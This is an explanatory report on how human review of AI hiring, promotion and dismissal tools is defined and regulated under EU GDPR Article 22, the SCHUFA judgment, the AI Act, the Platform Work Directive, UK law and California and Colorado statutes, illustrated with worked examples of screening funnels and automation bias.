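# When AI recommends and a human decides: rules and evidence for hiring, promotion, performance and dismissal

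## What it means for AI to recommend and a human to decide

Employers use artificial intelligence (AI) to find candidates, sort applications, score tests and interviews, rate staff, and flag people for promotion, discipline or dismissal. Many employers and lawmakers support a recommend-only rule, under which software may advise on these decisions but a human must make them. Workday's *AI in Hiring*, a page about the company's own recruiting software, says that the AI supplies information about how well an application matches the job, and the hiring team decides whether and how to use it. Mills (2026), in *When AI should—and shouldn’t—handle hiring*, reports a similar view from Thomas Ioele, who runs the staffing firm TalentBridge. He thinks AI can help screen and organise candidates, while recruiters judge motivation, fit and long-term potential. But screening usually means removing some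 candidates, so AI that helps with it may already be making part of the hiring decision.

People want a human in the process for several reasons, such as catching the software's mistakes and having somebody who answers for the outcome. Whether requiring a human decision achieves any of this depends on what the human does. "The human decides" may mean only that a person performs the last act, such as clicking "reject". It may mean that a person chose from the candidates the software showed them. Or it may mean that a person examined the particular case and could have come to a different result.

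Chief Talent Officer's *Set the AI influence ceiling before your tools set it for you* (2026) describes a tool that ranks 600 applicants, flags 450 as weak and removes them from the hiring manager's queue. The manager reviews the other 150, interviews eight and makes an offer. Although a human chose the new employee, no human decided to reject the 450 applicants the tool removed.

Employers seem unsure whether their AI tools recommend or decide. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, talked to over 30 employers for *Recruitment rewired*, a report published on 31 March 2026 (Technology's Legal Edge, 2026). Most thought their tools only supported decisions, but the ICO concluded in the chapter *Meaningful human involvement* that in practice they were using the tools to make decisions. The employers volunteered and the ICO did not audit them, so the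 finding does not show how common this is among British employers.

A decision is solely automated when no human takes a real part in it. Meaningful human review requires a person who has the authority, knowledge, information and time to reach a different result, and who uses them. Many decisions at work fall between these two. In *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents*, a review of 40 works on recruitment software, Zhao and Wei (2026) use separate labels for systems that only recommend, processes in which a human makes the final decision, and processes in which software decides an intermediate step.

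### One vacancy, from sourcing to offer

This section uses the example of a vacancy that draws 500 applications. The counts are invented, but 500 is a fairly ordinary number. The average opening drew about 242 applications in 2025, according to data from the hiring platform Greenhouse in IT Brew's *How to ensure AI tools aren’t filtering out good IT candidates*, and the security company Huntress gets between 600 and over 2,000 per role. Upturn (2021), an American research group, divides hiring into sourcing (getting people to apply), screening (filtering applicants and prioritising the rest), interviewing, and selection, which ends in an offer.

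Software starts narrowing the field before anyone applies. It may pick who sees the advertisement or which profiles come up when a recruiter searches. At Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, recruiters work from a database of over 180,000 CVs, and since 2023 a recommender system has shown them a list of candidates before they run their own searches. Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, found that these recruiters viewed about 106 CVs per job on average and contacted about 23 people. Recruiters can skip the list and search the whole database, so the list influences whom they consider without excluding anyone. Some newer tools also prepare the outreach to candidates. Onrec's *AI agents are entering recruitment. Where should human judgement begin?* (2026) distinguishes drafting a message from deciding who gets it. Someone who never gets the message may never apply, and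 then no later reviewer can notice the omission.

Some application forms ask yes-or-no questions, such as whether the applicant has the right to work in the country or holds a required licence, and software rejects anyone who answers no. ICO's *Key findings* reports that employers call these "kill questions". The ICO does not count the rejections as decisions, because the software applies a fixed rule and does not evaluate anyone. That seems fair when the law bars the applicant from the job, but it is less reassuring when the requirement itself is a poor one. In a 2021 survey by Harvard Business School and Accenture, covered by HR Dive, 88% of employers said that their process rejected qualified, high-skilled candidates who did not exactly match the criteria. The survey measured employers' beliefs about their own systems rather than counting lost candidates, but employers had little reason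 to exaggerate the problem.

The system then scores the remaining 460 on their CVs or on an online assessment. Suppose 260 fall below a pass mark of 60 and get an automatic rejection email. The system ranks the other 200. A recruiter opens the top 20 files and picks eight people, and a manager interviews the eight and hires one. Software can influence this last stage too, for instance by scoring interview transcripts.

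So 480 of the 500 applicants are rejected without anybody opening their files. In *Help Wanted*, Rieke and Bogen (2018) described hiring as a cumulative series of small decisions, and observed that the tools of the time rarely made the decision to hire but often automated rejections. This helps explain why an employer can sincerely believe that it follows the recommend-only rule. It focuses on the person it hired, and a human did choose that person.

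Zhao and Wei write the sequence as a chain of shrinking sets. Let *C* be everyone available, *R* the pool that the search recalls, and *F* the part of *R* that survives the filters. To include the human, let *V* be the people in *F* whose files a person opens. Then *V* ⊆ *F* ⊆ *R* ⊆ *C*, and the hire comes from *V*. However well the manager judges the people in *V*, he or she cannot choose anyone lost earlier. Moderate losses multiply. If each of three steps keeps 90% of the well-qualified people who reach it, 73% get through all three; at 80% a step, about half do. Joseph Fuller, who discussed the Harvard and Accenture report with WorkingNation, makes the same complaint. He says that the filters add up, and that many people who are 80% or 90% of the way to being qualified drop out without any human having assessed them.

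### How each kind of output constrains the human

A system's output is what it gives the human, such as a score, a ranking, a shortlist, a flag, a classification, a summary or a written recommendation. These outputs leave the recruiter with quite different amounts of choice, although vendors may describe them all as information for the recruiter.

A cut-off score removes options from the person deciding. The largest body of data on such a cut-off comes from pymetrics, a vendor whose software scored applicants from 0 to 1 on how they played a set of online games. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) covers 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions from late 2018 to the end of 2022. On the vendor's advice, the researchers split the scores at 0.5 into "recommend" and "do not recommend". On average, 41.8% of applications were in the "do not recommend"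 group. The researchers treat these as rejections because the average position drew 2,404 applications, too many, in their view, for anyone to have reviewed them all by hand.

That is an inference, because the data include the recommendations but not what employers did with them, and some employers received the scores as colour codes or in five tiers. The inference may fail where there are fewer applications. Bommasani and colleagues cite earlier work in which applicants from the bottom half of a ranking still made the shortlist 18 to 31% of the time. The same output can therefore be only advice when few people apply but effectively exclude an applicant when many do.

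A ranking leaves every option open but directs the recruiter's attention. *The Initial Screening Order Problem* (Alvarez, Mastropietro and Ruggieri, 2023) draws on work with the personnel department of a large European company, where some staff read the whole pool of candidates and others read only part of it. The paper models the second group as going down the list and stopping once they have enough acceptable people. Order makes no difference to a perfectly consistent reader who goes through everything, except in ties, but it can determine whom a reader who stops early selects. If 30 of 200 ranked applicants would meet the recruiter's standard and there are eight interview places, a recruiter who stops after finding eight will interview the highest-ranked eight of the 30 and never compare them with the other 22. The paper also models a reader who tires and grows inconsistent, in which case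 a candidate's position affects how they are judged. The results on fatigue come from simulation, not from watching recruiters choose, but the company's staff did work under time pressure, aiming to spend one minute on each candidate. At that pace the top 20 files take twenty minutes, 500 take more than eight hours, and pymetrics's average of 2,404 would take a full working week.

Rankings can also overstate trivial differences between similar people, as Rieke and Bogen noted. A recruiter may open applicant 20's file but not applicant 21's, even though their scores differ by only a fraction of a point.

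A recommendation to advance, reject or dismiss sets a default, because disagreeing with it takes more effort than clicking to agree. The human needs a reason and may face an awkward conversation. The strength of the default depends on what happens if the human does nothing. Chief Talent Officer proposes a four-step scale on which AI may assist, inform, recommend or determine, where "determine" means that the output takes effect unless someone steps in. The scale is one practitioner's framework and has not been tested as a measuring instrument, but it makes a distinction that is missing from the phrase "human in the loop". A "reject" label is a recommendation if it waits for a recruiter to act on it, and a determination if the rejection goes out automatically unless someone stops it.

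An AI summary of a candidate selects which facts the recruiter sees. In AI interviews, according to TechTarget, software can condense the answers, highlight some of them and package the result for the recruiter. Someone who reads only the summary cannot tell what it left out. The wording may also vary for reasons unrelated to the applicant's record. In *Bias in the Tails*, Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) had four language models write nearly a million summaries of synthetic résumés that, within each matched set, differed only in the name. The three factual sentences in each summary stayed largely stable, but the fourth, which assessed how well the applicant suited the job, varied with the name, slightly in most cases and more in a few extreme ones. The models dated from 2024 and another language model stood in for the recruiter, so the experiment identifies a weak point in the process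 but does not show how much it influences people.

An employer can move from one kind of output to another without anyone approving the change. Chief Talent Officer describes a typical path in which a tool first summarises résumés and then ranks them, someone sets a cut-off because the volume is overwhelming, and eventually the cut-off triggers rejection emails. The human role shrinks at each step.

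### Four cases

Much of the disagreement about the rule comes from people having different situations in mind. Four cases cover most of the range.

1. The system rejects every applicant who scores below 60, and nobody reads their files.
2. A recruiter opens only the top 20 files of the ranking and picks eight people to interview.
3. A manager reads the files of all eight and interviews them with their scores on screen.
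4. A performance tool flags an employee for dismissal, and a manager confirms within a minute.

In case 1 the only human contribution is the number 60, which somebody chose before any of these people applied. Case 2 is harder to classify because the recruiter exercised judgment about 20 applicants and none about the 180 below them, although the same recruiter may later press the button that rejects all 180. Case 3 is probably what most defenders of the rule have in mind, but the score may still influence the manager, who may hear the same interview answer more kindly from a candidate who scored 91 than from one who scored 64. The manager in case 4 has full authority to disagree but does not look at the employee's file, and with only one file to review, does not have the recruiter's excuse of too many applicants.

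The law does not treat these cases alike. ICO's *Understanding how meaningful human involvement applies* gives worked examples close to the first three. It counts rejections like those in cases 1 and 2 as solely automated, and a choice based on face-to-face interviews as human. According to Staney (2026), in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*, Colorado's new rules presume that a score influenced the decision if the employer reviewed it.

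### Names for what the human does

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system when other available evidence should have led to a different result. It takes two forms. In the first, a person follows wrong advice. For example, a system recommends an applicant for a driving job, and the recruiter advances her even though her file shows that her licence has lapsed. In the second, a person misses a problem that the system failed to flag. For example, a tool that checks for false credentials raises no alert, and the recruiter overlooks a degree from a university that does not exist. Rieke and Bogen use the term for giving undue weight to what the screen shows, which fits the first form better than the second.

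Algorithm aversion, the opposite failing, is the tendency to reject an algorithm's advice even when it is better than one's own judgment. An example is a sales manager who discards a test that has predicted sales well for years because he trusts the impressions he forms of people over lunch. Kaya and Bogers cite an experiment by Lacroux and Martin-Lacroux in which recruiters trusted recommendations from human experts more than recommendations from AI. This result only suggests aversion, because lower trust counts as aversion only if the AI's advice was at least as good as the experts'.

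Rubber-stamping means approving the output without examining the case. The manager in case 4 does this, as does a hiring manager in one of the ICO's case studies, who uses a tool that rates candidates red, amber or green. He was trained to review every score, but he concentrates on the greens and only glances at the reds before rejecting them. Rubber-stamping describes a procedure, whereas automation bias describes an error. A manager can rubber-stamp a recommendation that happens to be correct, or study the file for an hour and still give the score too much weight.

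An override is a human decision that departs from the system's recommendation. For example, a recruiter overrides the system when she invites the applicant it ranked 140th because she knows how demanding his last employer was. An override can correct a mistake or introduce one, so a high override rate does not by itself show that the review is good.

### Promotion, performance and dismissal

Most of these examples come from hiring, but the rule also applies once a person has the job. The ICO's *Automated decision-making and profiling for recruitment and selection* treats promotion, like shortlisting and rejection, as a decision that counts as solely automated unless it has real human involvement. The main difference is that a manager usually knows the employee and can check the tool's output against her own evidence, whereas a recruiter may know nothing about an applicant beyond what is on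 the screen. But knowing employees also leads to favouritism and grudges, and the manager's evidence may be less independent of the tool than it looks if the tool learned from the ratings she gave last year.

A flag for dismissal can also rest on far more evidence than a hiring score, because an applicant supplies a CV and perhaps an hour of tests, while an employee leaves months of sales figures, response times and customer scores. That makes the flag harder to check in a minute. The employee can explain that her figures fell because she took over the worst accounts, or that she was on leave in March, while a rejected applicant seldom gets the chance to respond. The manager in case 4 can use her explanation only if he speaks to her before he confirms the recommendation.

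## European and British rules on automated employment decisions

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts, but does not ban, solely automated employment decisions. It stops applying once a human takes a real part in the decision, so employers need to know how much the human has to do. The EU's AI Act, by contrast, regulates hiring software whether or not a human decides, but its main duties for such software do not apply until December 2027.

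### From France's 1978 law to Article 22

France's data protection law of 6 January 1978 barred courts from basing any judgment about a person's behaviour on an automated profile of their personality. Employers, like other private bodies and public authorities, could use such a profile as long as it was not the sole basis of the decision. This was an early version of the rule that an automated system may recommend an employment decision but not make it.

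Article 15 of the 1995 Data Protection Directive extended the idea to the whole EU. It covered decisions that had legal or other significant effects on a person and were based solely on automated processing meant to evaluate that person. Performance at work was the first example it listed. Directives take effect through national laws, which differed in this case. *WP29 draft guidelines on profiling and automated decision making under the GDPR*, a note by the law firm Allen & Overy, contrasts Belgium, the Netherlands and the Czech Republic, which came closer to a general ban, with the UK, whose 1998 Act only let people object by written notice.

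The GDPR, which has applied directly in every member state since May 2018, replaced Article 15 of the 1995 Data Protection Directive with its own Article 22. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing, including profiling, if those decisions have legal effects for them or affect them in a similarly significant way. Profiling means any automated use of personal data to evaluate someone, such as to predict their performance at work. The GDPR's preamble gives online recruitment without human intervention as an example of such a decision.

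In the SCHUFA judgment (*Case C‑634/21*, 2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, although it is worded as a right. An employer can therefore breach it even if nobody complains, which helps applicants who don't know that software rejected them.

### What counts as human involvement

Under the Article 29 Data Protection Working Party's *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2017), often cited as WP251, an employer cannot avoid Article 22 by having someone click "confirm" on each rejection, even though a literal reading of "solely" would allow it. The Working Party was the EU's advisory body on data protection. Its successor, the European Data Protection Board, endorsed the guidelines in 2018. They do not bind the courts, but they remain the data protection authorities' main statement of the test.

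Under WP251, an employer cannot escape Article 22 by fabricating human involvement. Human oversight must be meaningful. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. Actual practice matters as well as job descriptions. If someone routinely applies automatically generated profiles without influencing the result, the decision is still solely automated. A decision is not solely automated if a human reviews the recommendation and takes other factors into account before deciding.

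Meaningful human review takes time, but the test in WP251 does not include time as a criterion or set a minimum. A manager may have authority, training and a complete file, but only forty seconds per case. It seems unlikely that anyone could consider all the relevant data that quickly, and a regulator would probably agree.

The Working Party also expects employers to use their data protection impact assessment, the written risk analysis that the GDPR requires for high-risk processing, to record how much human involvement there is in a decision and at what stage. The duty to carry out an assessment also covers partly automated decisions, so adding a human reviewer does not exempt an employer from it.

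### Exceptions and safeguards

Article 22 permits a solely automated decision only when it is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person, when EU or national law authorises it and provides safeguards, or when the person explicitly consents.

Employers are most likely to rely on the contract exception. The Article 29 Data Protection Working Party accepts that a business with tens of thousands of applications for one opening may need fully automated means to sift out irrelevant ones and produce a shortlist. But automation is not "necessary" if a less intrusive method would also work. The employer with 500 applications in the running example would struggle to meet that standard, because a recruiter spending a minute on each could read them all in just over a working day. Consent is also hard to rely on, because the GDPR requires people to give it freely, and an applicant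 who thinks she won't be hired if she refuses has little freedom to do so.

An employer that relies on contract or consent must let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. WP251 sets a similar standard for this later review. The reviewer must have the authority and capability to change the decision, and should thoroughly assess all relevant data, including anything the applicant adds. The employer must also give meaningful information about the logic involved, but need not disclose the full algorithm. Stricter conditions apply to sensitive data such as health, ethnic origin or trade union membership.

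A human can therefore review the case before the decision, which takes the decision outside Article 22, or afterwards, as a safeguard for a decision that Article 22 still covers. Reviewing afterwards takes much less work. If the software emails rejections to 260 people and ten of them object, somebody has to read ten files instead of 260. But only applicants who suspect a mistake and ask for a review get one.

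The contract exception may become wider. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a "Digital Omnibus" that would amend the GDPR and other laws. Under the proposal, an automated decision could count as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. This would remove the obvious objection to automatically screening 500 applicants, but they would keep their right to human intervention. A separate omnibus on AI, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), became law first. It amends the AI Act and the EU's aviation and machinery regulations but does not change Article 22 of the GDPR.

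### When a score is itself the decision

SCHUFA, a German credit agency, sells lenders scores that estimate how likely each consumer is to repay. A lender turned down a woman whom the judgment calls OQ after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked the agency to disclose the data it held on her and erase entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the individual factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the decisions, an argument that employers and software vendors also use to defend hiring tools.

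The data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse declined to act against SCHUFA, and OQ appealed. The administrative court in Wiesbaden then asked the CJEU whether producing the score was itself an automated decision. The Court answered on 7 December 2023, after examining the three conditions in Article 22.

1. There must be a decision. The GDPR does not define the word, and the preamble uses it broadly enough to include "a measure" that significantly affects someone. The Court held that this can cover the result of a calculation, such as a probability that a person will repay.
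2. The decision must rest solely on automated processing. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA calculated the score automatically. The Court applied this condition to the calculation and did not ask how bank staff handled applications afterwards.
3. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects. The German court had found that when a consumer applied for a loan with an insufficient score, the bank refused in almost all cases. On those facts the score affected her significantly.

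The Court concluded that producing the score is itself an automated decision where a third party "draws strongly" on it to establish, implement or end a contract with the person. It reasoned that counting only the bank's refusal as a decision would leave a gap in protection. The applicant could not demand the logic of the score from SCHUFA, because SCHUFA would have decided nothing, and the bank generally did not have that information to give. Scoring of this kind is therefore unlawful unless one of the exceptions applies. The Court left the Wiesbaden judges to decide whether German law provided one, but noted that those judges had serious doubts.

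Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* takes the judgment to mean that human involvement at the banks made no difference, because the people involved almost always followed the scores. This describes the outcome fairly, but the Court had little evidence about what those people did. A commentary in Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the Court relied on the referring court's description of how lenders use the scores, and finds it less clear that a score is a decision at all.

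### What SCHUFA implies for a hiring score

The same reasoning could apply to hiring, because a vendor's score is an automated evaluation of a person and an employer might draw strongly on it when deciding whom to offer a contract. But the question of what "draws strongly" means in practice, raised in a commentary on Mondaq, is harder to answer for hiring than for lending.

In SCHUFA, it was significant that a low score was followed by rejection "in almost all cases". The same finding would be weak evidence in a hiring case, because employers reject nearly all applicants anyway. Suppose the software scores 460 applicants, 260 of them below 60, and the recruiter has eight interview places. Even if she never looked at the scores, about 98% of the low scorers would not get an interview. A better test is whether low scorers get interviews at a lower rate than high scorers with similar files.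 A recruiter who ignored the scores would pick four or five of her eight interviewees from the 260, while one who followed them closely would pick none.

Reviewers may nearly always agree with the software because they do not check its output, or because they check it and find it right. WP251 would treat these cases differently, since its test is whether the human considered other factors. SCHUFA puts more weight on the score's role in the outcome, so an employer whose managers nearly always agree with the tool cannot be sure that its decisions count as human, even if the managers read every file carefully and the tool is accurate.

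Who produces the score also matters. SCHUFA was a separate company that kept its method from both the lenders and OQ. If an employer builds and runs its own tool, it is responsible for both the score and the choice, and most of the gap that worried the Court disappears. If a vendor computes the score and keeps the method secret, the applicant is in much the same position as OQ. The ruling mentions only credit agencies and the third parties that use their scores, but its broad reading of "decision" is not limited to them. Extending it to hiring vendors therefore seems plausible, though the judgment does not settle the point.

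### The AI Act

The AI Act of 2024 puts the heaviest duties on systems it classes as high-risk, and point 4 of its Annex III lists employment among the high-risk areas. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 57* says employment systems are classed as high-risk because they can affect people's careers, livelihoods and rights as workers. The recital covers recruitment and selection, promotion and termination, the allocation of tasks based on behaviour or personal traits, and the monitoring or evaluation of staff.

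Adding a real human reviewer takes a decision outside Article 22, but the AI Act leaves much less room for that. McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight*, a law firm note on the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026), warns employers that a human in the loop does not by itself change a system's classification. Human involvement counts only as evidence for an exemption, which covers software that does a narrow procedural or preparatory task or improves work that a human has already completed. The Slovenian regulator AKOS explains in *High risk AI systems* that the exemption is closed to any Annex III system that profiles individuals. Since profiling includes predicting performance at work, few tools that score applicants can qualify. In one example, the Commission rules out the exemption for a tool that recommends candidates to employers,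 because the recommendations directly affect whom the employer sees.

Two articles set out the human's role. The first, Article 14, requires the provider, usually the vendor, to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use (consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 14*). The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output in any particular case, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, especially when the system supplies information or recommendations for human decisions.

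The article is stricter about remote biometric identification, the recognition of people at a distance from their faces or other physical traits. At least two competent people must normally verify a match separately before anyone acts on it. The article does not require a second person to verify a performance tool's recommendation to dismiss someone.

Article 26 covers the deployer, in this case the employer. Employers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support (Springlex, *Article 26 Obligations of deployers of high-risk AI systems*, 2024). "Support" could reasonably include enough time, though the article does not mention time. Before using a high-risk system at work, employers must also inform the affected workers and their representatives (European Commission, *Article 26*, paragraph 7).

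These duties concern the conditions for good review, but an employer could appoint a competent, trained overseer who knows about automation bias and still approves everything. Ruschemeier (2025) and a co-author criticise the Act for requiring awareness of automation bias without directly regulating the risk, and for concentrating on providers when people's work setting also causes the bias. They want technical standards to draw on research into how people use AI. A regulator can check a training certificate much more easily than whether somebody exercised judgment, and *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) calls it a challenge to define when oversight is truly effective, or when an overseer has recognised the bias.

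Articles 14 and 26 do not bind employers yet. The duties for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Under the amended *Article 113*, both articles will apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027. A vendor that has lawfully put a model of a system on the market before that date can keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design.

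The same amending regulation softened the general duty to train staff in AI. Employers must support their staff's AI literacy, but they need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. Article 26 will be stricter about overseers, because it requires that they be competent.

### Platform work and dismissal by a human

The EU's strictest rule covers people who work through digital platforms, such as couriers and ride-hailing drivers. The Platform Work Directive of 2024 requires a human to make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's contract or account, or any other decision that does equivalent harm. Article 22 of the GDPR allows automated termination if it is necessary for the contract or the worker explicitly consents, but the directive has neither exception. The directive's rule protects self-employed people as well as employees.

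Platforms must have enough staff to oversee their systems. These overseers need the competence, training and authority to override automated decisions, and the directive protects them from dismissal or discipline for doing so. Without such protection, a reviewer with formal authority to disagree with the software may still expect trouble from her boss if she does it often. Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act largely do not address this problem.

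Workers can ask for an explanation of decisions that an automated system made or supported. If the platform suspends or ends an account, it must give written reasons by the day the decision takes effect. The worker can then request a review, and the platform has two weeks to send a precise and substantiated written reply. If the decision infringed the worker's rights, the platform must correct it or, if that is impossible, pay compensation.

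Member states have until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. Until a country does so, a courier there generally cannot rely on it directly against a private platform, although the GDPR already applies. The directive gives none of these rights to warehouse or office workers whose employer is not a platform, even if the employer uses similar software.

### The British test

The UK kept Article 22 after leaving the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced it with Articles 22A to 22D of the UK GDPR. A decision is now solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached through profiling. The Act does not define meaningful involvement, but ministers may do so in regulations.

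This brings into the statute an idea that EU authorities had put only in guidance, but the consequences are milder in Britain. An EU employer may make a solely automated hiring decision only under an exception, while a British employer may generally make one if it tells the applicant, lets her comment on the decision and contest it, and offers human intervention. Tighter limits still apply if the decision relies even partly on sensitive data, such as health or ethnic origin.

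A British employer therefore has less reason to pretend that a human decided. But it still has to recognise that its process is automated, and many of the employers in the ICO's *Recruitment rewired* did not. An employer that believes its tool only supports decisions probably won't offer applicants the safeguards the Act requires.

The ICO's recruitment guidance covers much of what the Act leaves open. In its worked examples, the ICO considers what the recruiter did in each applicant's case, so reviewing the shortlist does not count as reviewing the people left off it.

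### The four cases under these rules

In case 1, the system rejects everyone who scores below 60. These rejections are solely automated under both EU and UK rules, because setting a pass mark in advance is no substitute for considering an applicant's data. They are probably unlawful in the EU, where the contract exception is hard to claim for 500 applications, but lawful in the UK if the employer provides the safeguards.

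Case 2 is less certain in the EU. The recruiter takes a real part in deciding among the 20 people whose files she opens. For the other 180, the ICO would find a solely automated decision, and WP251 suggests the same conclusion, since she considers none of their data. An employer could reply that she was free to read further and chose to stop, so the ranking was only advice. That reply is weak if she always stops at 20, but stronger if she sometimes reads further down the list, samples the lower ranks or searches the pool for a particular kind of experience. WP251 and SCHUFA do not specify how much of this would be enough.

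The manager in case 3, who reads eight files and conducts eight interviews, meets the WP251 test if those files and interviews can change his mind. The ICO also treats such a choice as human. In the EU, SCHUFA leaves some doubt, because if he repeatedly picks the highest scorer, a rejected finalist could argue that he draws strongly on the score and that the real decision came before the interview.

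Dismissal, as in case 4, has legal effects because it ends a contract. The manager's one-minute confirmation looks like the token gesture that WP251 excludes, and the British test should give the same result. Any dispute is likely to be about evidence, because the manager may say that he already knew the employee's record and needed only a minute, and neither test sets a minimum review time. Dutch judges faced a similar question about human involvement in cases brought by Uber and Ola drivers. For platform workers, the directive adds that a human must take the decision, but a platform could still argue that a quick confirmation satisfies this, and national courts will have to decide.

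From December 2027, Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act should apply to newly marketed tools in all four cases, including the careful interviews in case 3. They would give a regulator grounds to ask who oversaw the tool, what training that person had, and whether the employer gave them the support to reject its recommendations. They would not invalidate the dismissal in case 4.

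## American state rules on automated employment decisions

The United States has no federal counterpart to Article 22 of the GDPR, so the rules vary by state. California's new employment statute, SB 947, requires a human check when an employer relies mainly on software to discipline or dismiss someone. The state's privacy regulations also cover hiring, but apply only when no human plays a proper part in the decision. Colorado's SB 26-189 applies whenever software has more than a trivial influence on an employment decision, even if a human also examined the case carefully. Employers must comply with Colorado's law and the automated-decision part of California's privacy regulations from 1 January 2027, and with SB 947 from 1 July 2027. New York City's older Local Law 144 requires bias audits of hiring tools.

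### Discipline and dismissal under SB 947

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 947 on 30 September 2026. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), bars employers from relying solely on an automated decision system to discipline or dismiss an employee. An employer that "primarily relies" on the system's output must direct a human to corroborate the decision. If the human cannot corroborate the output, or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer must not use it for that decision.

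The statute covers software that uses machine learning, statistics, data analytics or AI to produce a simplified output, such as a score or recommendation, that assists or replaces human discretion. It excludes databases and calculators. The law therefore covers a tool that turns monthly sales into a performance rating, but probably not a table of those sales.

The statute does not define "primarily", and the word could mean different things. Suppose a tool flags a call-centre worker as a poor performer, and her manager then finds two customer complaints in her file and dismisses her. "Primarily" could refer to the evidence that weighed most in the decision, in which case the employer can point to the complaints. This reading depends heavily on the manager's own account of his reasoning. The word could also refer to whether the dismissal would have happened without the flag, and without it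 nobody may have opened her file. That reading would cover most uses of a flagging tool, since its purpose is to identify workers for managers to review.

The burden of proof makes this vagueness less useful to employers. In a case about sole reliance or missing corroboration, once someone shows that the employer used a system to make the decision, the employer must prove either that it did not primarily rely on the system or that it met the duties to corroborate and give notice. The employer will struggle to prove either if the manager kept no record of his reasons.

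The trigger in the clause that shifts the burden mentions "a disciplinary or deactivation decision" but omits termination, so an employer could argue that the burden does not shift in a dismissal case. A court would probably reject that argument, since the same sentence later mentions termination. Deactivation usually means closing a platform worker's account. The word looks like a drafting leftover, because the successive summaries in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) show that legislators dropped deactivation from the bill's main duties and replaced "worker" with "employee".

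### What counts as corroboration

Under the final text of SB 947, the human may corroborate the decision with the data that the system collected or used to produce its output, or with other supporting information, such as managers' evaluations, personnel files, the employee's work, peer reviews or interviews with witnesses. Because the statute joins the two with "or", the system's own data can be enough. Earlier drafts reportedly called for an independent investigation, a much stricter requirement.

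Suppose a tool flags a salesman for dismissal because his sales fell by 40% in March. His manager checks the March figures, sees the fall and confirms the dismissal, not knowing that the salesman was on leave for half the month. The manager has arguably corroborated the flag, but he has learned only that the tool read the figures correctly. Such a check can catch a faulty calculation or a mix-up between two employees. It is much less likely to catch accurate but misleading data, which seem to be the more common danger when a tool judges people by sales figures or response times. The manager must not use an output he has found to be incomplete, but he has no explicit duty to look for missing information.

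The employee could supply the missing fact, but the statute does not require anyone to ask her before the decision. When the employer tells her the outcome, it must also give her a written notice stating that it primarily relied on a system, that a human reviewed the decision and corroborated the output, and whom she can contact. She can then ask for a description of the data about her that the system used. According to CalMatters, earlier versions of the bill would have entitled her to a copy of the most recent 12 months of that data. The statute gives her no right to a second review, so if the description reveals a mistake, she must either persuade the employer to reconsider or complain to the state.

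The civil penalty is $500 per violation. An employer that dismissed 40 people on uncorroborated flags would owe $20,000 if each dismissal counted once, a small sum for a large company. The other remedies may matter more. California's Labor Commissioner can investigate, issue citations and order temporary relief, and public prosecutors can sue for remedies that include injunctions, punitive damages and legal fees. But legislators removed a clause that would have let workers sue for damages under the act, so its force depends largely on how actively officials enforce it. A union contract can also waive the entire statute if it does so explicitly and includes its own protections against algorithmic management.

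### Why SB 947 leaves out hiring

SB 947 was a second attempt after Newsom vetoed SB 7, a broader bill known as the "No Robo Bosses Act", in October 2025. SB 7 would also have required employers to notify people before using automated systems for a wide range of employment decisions. In his veto message, Newsom agreed that employers could misuse these systems, but objected that the notices would burden businesses using even harmless tools and that some of the restrictions were too broad. He also wanted to see how well the state's new privacy regulations worked before adding another law.

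The 2026 bill dealt with most of this by covering less. It does not require employers to give notice before using a tool, and its rules on human review cover only discipline and dismissal. Starting there is defensible, because losing a job usually does more harm than failing to get one, and an employer dismisses far fewer people than it rejects. But the employer with 500 applications can still reject 260 of them automatically without breaching California's ban on sole reliance. The ban also does not cover a manager who passes over an employee for promotion because of a score, unless the manager does it as a form of discipline.

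### The three-part test in California's privacy regulations

For hiring, the relevant California rules are the regulations under the California Consumer Privacy Act, the state's general privacy law. They apply to technology that processes personal information and replaces, or "substantially" replaces, human decision-making. Taft, Stettinius & Hollister's *Reminder* (2026), a law firm's note, sets out what a human must do for the decision to count as human. The reviewer must:

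1. know how to interpret and use the technology's output to make the decision;
2. review and analyse the output and any other information relevant to making or changing the decision;
3. have the authority to make or change the decision on the basis of that analysis.

The reviewer has to meet all three conditions. A recruiter who does not know whether a score of 64 measures skill or resemblance to past employees fails the first. A recruiter who understands the scores but reads nothing else fails the second. An assistant who studies every file but needs permission to depart from the ranking fails the third. The test closely resembles the one in WP251, and neither sets a minimum time for the review.

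If the reviewer meets the test, the tool falls outside the rules on automated decisions. Otherwise, the employer must tell people in advance that it uses the technology, explain in plain language on request how the output contributed to the decision, and generally let people opt out. The employer does not have to offer an opt-out if it lets people appeal to a human, and some workforce uses have their own exceptions. Taft, Stettinius & Hollister point out that an opt-out in practice requires a second process without the technology. This would be difficult for an employer that bought the software because it could not read 500 applications.

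So an employer has a fairly strong reason to provide proper human review, since it then does not have to provide the notices, explanations and opt-outs. This incentive seems sensible because it rewards employers for the kind of review most people hope for, and careful employers do not have to send out paperwork about a score that played a small part in the decision.
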